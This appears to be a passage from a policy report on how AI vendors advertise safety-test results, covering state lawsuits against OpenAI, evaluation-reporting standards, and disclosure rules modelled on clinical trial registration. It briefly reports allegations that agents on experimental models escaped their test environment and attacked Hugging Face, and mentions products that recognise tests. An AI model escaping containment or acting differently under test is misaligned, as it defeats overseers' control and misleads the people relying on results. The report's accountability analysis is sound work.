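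Some of the statements Florida objects to are general, such as OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission", and OpenAI could argue that they are puffery. The allegation about testing is easier to assess because a court can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff did. Florida would still have to show what "adequate" testing meant to a reasonable customer.

In its list of deceptive statements, Florida doesn't accuse OpenAI of misreporting an independent test. It uses outside studies as evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable or dangerous, but some of them don't support that claim well. One found errors in about 45 percent of answers about the news from several companies' chatbots. Another found that chatbots often encouraged troubled teenagers' bad ideas, but it also gives combined results. Neither result shows how often ChatGPT itself failed. The state would have good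 reason to object if a vendor used a group average to advertise one product.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) describes Iowa's case as mainly about missing warnings and restrictions, while Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana allege misleading statements about safety. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause in OpenAI's testing of advanced models, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). Coverage of the eight suits focuses on OpenAI's general assurances and ChatGPT's behaviour, and doesn't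 mention an advertised test result.

OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. The first part is a comparative safety claim, so if OpenAI used the phrase in advertising, the substantiation rule would require it to have evidence about its competitors' protections.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over how it tests its models, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had misleadingly assured the public that it tested models in secure, closely monitored environments. It also alleges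 that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, Barmann writes. That may bear on whether OpenAI was negligent, but it doesn't answer the allegation that the company misdescribed its precautions. If the case goes to trial, the court may have to decide how closely a company's description of its safety testing must match the testing it does. Vendors that advertise outside evaluations make similar statements about which version the tester examined and with which safeguards.

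## Disclosure rules and the failures each would catch

Advertising law can penalize misleading claims, but it rarely makes vendors publish results they would rather leave out. A disclosure rule does make them publish such results, by requiring specified facts whenever someone publishes or advertises a test result. Several groups have proposed rules for AI evaluations since 2025, but these are written for technical reports, testers and auditors, and mostly don't cover vendors' press releases.

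### What the current proposals require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a checklist for the part of a system card that covers chemical and biological weapons. A developer that follows it names the exact model version, the active safeguards and the methods used to get the best performance out of the model. The developer also reports the number of questions and runs, the scores and their margin of error, which results would have pointed to a dangerous capability, and whether anyone disagreed about how to interpret the results. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer shows it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body instead.

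McCaslin and colleagues mention private testing on Arena as a warning of what could happen with safety tests. But the summary checklist for their reporting standard has no item for how many variants or tests a developer tried, so a developer could report only its best result and still satisfy the checklist. The standard covers how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, and it doesn't apply to advertising.

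Some of the 23 experts consulted on STREAM work for frontier AI companies, but no company appears to have publicly committed to following it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the STREAM checklist to three reports that predate it, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each included useful details that the other two lacked, which suggests the companies could meet much more of the standard just by copying each other's reporting practices.

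The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testers, wrote AEF-1, a standard for testers. Under it, a vendor may not control the tester's organisation or finances, and the tester must disclose its conflicts of interest. The standard also covers access to models, payments that depend on the findings, and when staff must step aside (Dave, Truong and colleagues, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, 2026). Early adopters include the testers Transluce, METR and SecureBio (AI Evaluator Forum, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, 2026).

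That document, an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets similar conditions for testers who work inside AI companies. Testers should keep full control of what they write. A vendor could request redactions only for a limited time and only to protect things like security, privacy and trade secrets. A contract that requires the vendor's approval before publication, as OpenAI's have, would not meet these conditions.

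*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists conflicts that the AEF-1 checklist misses. Under the checklist, evaluators must state whether staff work for the vendor or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but they need not disclose recent jobs or pending offers. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months. One person who assessed Anthropic for METR was discussing a job at Anthropic, but METR could still correctly answer "No". Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required.

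AEF-1 also doesn't expressly stop a vendor's competitor from controlling the tester. In November OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, although Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work. Bak-Coleman thinks the industry has clearly captured the evaluations. The examples show that the checklist needs a look-back period and a rule about competitors, though they don't establish that any finding was wrong. Like STREAM, AEF-1 doesn't regulate the vendor's advertising claims.

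Fortune (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January. The Decoder writes that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI company employees. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out the institute's proposal for outsiders to verify a developer's safety and security claims using confidential information. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

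The proposal has four assurance levels. AAL-1, a time-limited audit, is the baseline for all frontier developers, and AAL-2 is the next goal for the most advanced ones. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* says an AAL-2 audit should uncover cherry-picked results. Neither STREAM's checklist nor AEF-1 is designed to do this. The consultancy RockCyber notes in its summary that the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

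No developer appears to have committed to AVERI's levels, but some companies are moving towards deeper access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. AVERI's definition is broad enough to include claims in advertisements, but an auditor who checks a launch claim months later can't help the customers who relied on it at launch.

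### What trial registration changed in medicine

Medicine has long experience with a rule, missing from STREAM and AEF-1, that tests must be listed publicly before anyone knows the results. The case for this rule became much stronger in 2008, when *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, by Turner, Matthews and colleagues, compared journal articles about 12 antidepressants with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records of 74 trials.

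| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The published articles covered 51 trials and presented 94 percent of them as positive. The FDA judged only 51 percent of all the trials in its files to be positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did. The 22 missing trials are examples of selection, and the 11 that the articles presented more favourably than the FDA had are examples of framing. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing studies or journals had rejected them.

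In 2005 leading medical journals began to refuse trials that hadn't been registered in advance. They could set this condition because researchers needed to publish in them. Zarin, Tse and Ide reported in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* that the number of trials on the US registry rose by 73 percent over those months, from 13,153 to 22,714.

Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison in 2022 with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Seven of the 15 negative trials had appeared in journals as negative, compared with three of 36 in the first study. The other eight were still missing or misreported. The published articles still exaggerated the drugs' effects, but by about half as much as before. Registration was not the only thing that had changed, so it can't account for all of the improvement.

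A legal duty to report results did less on its own than lawmakers probably hoped. A 2007 US law requires many clinical trials to post their results within a year of completion. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that of 4,209 trials due to report, only 41 percent had done so on time and 64 percent had reported at all. The government had not fined anyone. Even so, the registry made it possible to count the missing results. AMTSO prevents such a count for antivirus tests by deleting the plans of tests that are never published.

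An outside tester knows about each entry before it has a score and could list it publicly at that point, as Arena could have done with Meta's 27 variants. Registering every internal run would be unrealistic, because an AI vendor can test a private variant in hours.

### Eight rules and what they miss

The table tests eight possible rules against failures already on record.

| Rule | What it would have exposed | What it misses |
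|---|---|---|
| Name the tested version and confirm that it is the one sold | Qihoo 360's switched antivirus engines, Meta's special Llama 4 entry | Products that recognise a test, like Tencent's |
| List every variant and withdrawn result | Private variants on Arena | Variants tried in-house, and poor results on other tests |
| Label unverified results | VectorCertain's 100 percent on MITRE's published attacks | Official results from a badly designed test |
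| Give absolute rates, attempt counts and error ranges beside any rank | Old Gold's trivial lead over other cigarettes | Tests that measure the wrong thing, such as BBQ accuracy as a measure of bias |
| Disclose payments and access terms | OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath | Hopes of future work or access |
| Publish opt-outs | Vendors that left MITRE's evaluations without an announcement | The real reason for leaving |
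| Date results and retest after changes | Palo Alto Networks' continued use of an old 100 percent | Changes that the vendor doesn't announce |
| Correct false claims by a deadline | Tesla's claim, still online ten months after the regulator's letter | News coverage that has already appeared, and claims that are true but misleading |

Companies can confirm that the version tested is the version released. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic ran its final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. But a vendor's confirmation is still only the vendor's claim, so testers should also buy access as an ordinary customer would and compare the answers. To catch products like Tencent's, they also have to keep changing their tests.

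The rule on variants is the most valuable, because buyers have no other way to find out how many variants there were. It should cover withdrawn results and the reason for each withdrawal, since a vendor may withdraw an entry because of a software fault. AMTSO already encourages testers to publish a policy on when they will drop a product and what they will announce, but it leaves the content of that policy to them.

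Even with a complete list from each tester, a vendor could enter ten different tests and advertise only one. The advertisement should also state how many outside safety tests the vendor entered in the past year and how many it won. If five equally safe models enter the same ten tests, each will win two on average, so a vendor that wrote "first in one of ten tests" would be reporting fewer wins than it would usually get by luck.

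The payments rule needs to cover permission to publish as well as fees, because an evaluator who was paid nothing may still have needed the vendor's approval. Bak-Coleman points out that testers may also soften their findings to be invited back. The rule can't catch this because the invitation hasn't happened yet and there is no payment to disclose.

*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by fathomai, warns that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. A vendor might change its service every week, though, and most changes won't affect safety, so a retesting rule has to specify which ones count. If a vendor changes the model's weights, system prompt or safeguards, a workable rule would make it describe the result as belonging to an earlier version until the new one is retested.

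Disclosure rules should set a deadline for taking down misleading claims. MLCommons gives companies three business days for claims about MLPerf, but its AILuminate guidelines contain no such deadline. A correction should also appear wherever the original claim did, because few people who saw an advertisement will go looking for a correction.

### What the rules would cost

Vendors may respond to stricter rules by withdrawing from evaluations. Three large security companies left MITRE's evaluations in 2025 and lost little, and AI companies are at least as free to leave. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that outside evaluation usually happens when a company agrees to it or pays for it. The AI companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, is careful to keep that choice in its *FMF Technical Report on Third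 Party Assessments* (2025), which describes its members' use of outside assessments "where appropriate".

This is a serious objection to rules that apply only to vendors that take part, because they leave a vendor that discloses honestly worse off than one that stays silent. It is weaker against publishing opt-outs, which puts vendors that leave at some disadvantage too. Testers can also keep testing models that are already public. Most of the other rules ask only for facts the vendor already has. If a vendor leaves to avoid revealing that it tried 27 variants, buyers lose a score they couldn't have interpreted without knowing that.

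The risk for testers is retaliation. CrowdStrike failed to stop NSS Labs from publishing, but NSS still had to defend itself in court, and a small research group might give in sooner. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites calls for a safe harbour, because researchers who probe models can lose their access or face legal threats. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering result.

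The antivirus industry's standard is a modest precedent. AMTSO forbids participating vendors from interfering with a tester's use of legally obtained products, and promises to defend compliant tests publicly. That helps a tester's reputation but doesn't cover its legal costs. Disclosure rules could also create new disputes, since a tester that published a withdrawn result might be breaking its contract. Testers need to put the right to publish in the contract before the test begins.

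Testers can follow all eight rules and still keep their test questions secret. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a Canadian proposal for "selective disclosure", which would keep sensitive material private while explaining a test's purpose and method. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a voluntary programme started in 2026, follows this pattern. It runs models on hidden data in a closed environment, and ANSI (2026) reports that the results will be public.

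Hidden questions aren't a complete solution either. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six AI vendors and 13 benchmarks. Hiding the questions and their weighting brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened the gap on a few. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast, but it suggests that a tester should check whether its secret test still matches what users need.

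The objection about small firms is strongest for retesting. If a full test costs $20,000 and a vendor repeats it after every monthly model change, it would spend $240,000 a year. That is about 0.02 percent of revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales and 12 percent for one with $2 million. The vendor could spend less by first rerunning a sample of the test and paying for the rest only if the answers had changed noticeably.

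Tech Policy Press published a proposal for frontier AI companies to pay into a common fund for independent assessments. The fund would weaken the tie between a tester and any one vendor, and could cover small firms' fees. But its largest contributors should have no say in which tests it pays for. Exempting small vendors from disclosure altogether would be a mistake, because buyers know least about them.

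### Who could enforce the rules

| Means | Who has to comply | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trademark | Anyone who uses the test's name in a claim | Quick, and covers advertising directly | No hold over vendors that don't mention the test |
| Contract | The tester and the vendor | Can cover variants, payments and publication | Can also be used to silence the tester |
| Procurement | Vendors that want a particular customer | Can require results from vendors that would otherwise opt out | Small buyers have little bargaining power |
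| Law | Every vendor in the jurisdiction | Can punish vendors that ignore testers and customers | Slow, and weak if nobody enforces it |

Trademark is the best tool for controlling how companies word their advertisements. A tester can let companies use its name only if their advertisements include the version, date, rate and "unverified" label. But it must not silence critics in the process, as MLCommons risks doing by banning everyone from publishing unofficial AILuminate results.

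Contracts are a good way to require disclosure of facts that only the tester and vendor know, such as the number of variants and the payment. A tester could refuse any entry whose vendor won't agree to publish these facts. A tester that did this alone might lose business to a more accommodating one, so testers would have to adopt the requirement together, perhaps through a standard like AEF-1. NSS Labs withdrew its antitrust case, but the case is still a warning that joint rules need a fair process.

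Procurement comes closest to what the medical journals did in 2005. A government department or a large bank could refuse to buy a model without a complete list of its outside safety tests. The Decoder reports that demands from business customers and insurers could push AI companies towards audits even if no law requires them. Other buyers would benefit only if the customer required the vendor to publish the list rather than send it privately.

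According to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a vendor could pass a narrow mandatory audit and advertise it as proof of general safety. Any audit law should therefore restrict how companies may describe the result.

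Experience with clinical trials suggests starting with testers and large customers, because they can immediately withhold something vendors want, whereas the US law on reporting trial results went largely unenforced for years. Legal action is still needed against vendors that make up results or ignore a tester's complaints, but the existing rule that advertisers need evidence for their claims already covers much of this.

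### What a buyer needs and what a regulator needs

To judge how the product on sale behaves and how it compares with the alternatives, a buyer needs a few facts in a standard form: the failure rate, the number of attempts, the version, the date and whether the lead could be due to luck. The buyer also needs to know the test's purpose. ISED advises evaluators to explain which risks a test covers and where its results apply, since a school may learn little about a homework tutor from a test of coding agents.

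A regulator has to find out whether those facts are true and how much harm the model could do in the worst case. It needs the contracts, the records of individual runs, the withdrawn results, the results from tests run without safeguards and, under strict security, the test questions. Publishing all of this would help attackers and overwhelm most buyers. Under STREAM's method, an independent body confirms confidential details, so buyers can rely on a check they couldn't do themselves.

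### A model claim

Here is how an invented vendor, Alder, could advertise a prompt injection result from an invented tester, Northlab:

> **Attackers hijacked Alder 4 in 12 of 600 test scenarios (2.0%) when allowed up to 15 attempts at each. This was the lowest rate of eight models, but the lead over second place (3.0%) may be due to luck.** This is an official result from version 2 of the Northlab Prompt Injection Test, run 2–13 November 2026, with a 95% range of 1.1% to 3.5%. Northlab tested Alder 4, build 1102, with the input filter on, as sold in the Business plan. It has not tested the Free plan, which has no filter. Alder entered two other variants, which scored 2.8% and 4.2%, and withdrew no results. It came first in one of the five outside safety tests it entered in the past year (full list linked). Alder paid Northlab $30,000 before the test. It could request redactions to protect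 trade secrets but could not block publication. It asked Northlab to leave out a cheaper model, Alder 4 Mini. Alder has not changed the model, its system prompt or its filter since the test. If it does, it will label this result "earlier version" until Northlab retests. Alder corrects errors within three business days of notice.

The warning about luck belongs in the main text, given the FTC's view of fine print. If the second-placed model failed in 18 scenarios, two equally safe models would split the 30 failures at least as unevenly as 12 to 18 about 36 percent of the time, assuming the scenarios are independent. If an advertisement has no room for the warning, Alder should drop the ranking and keep the failure rate.

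The notes fit in a launch announcement or on a product page. A poster or other short advertisement could carry just the first sentence, the version and a link. Alder would already have every fact in the notes except the error range and its rivals' scores, which Northlab could supply with the result.
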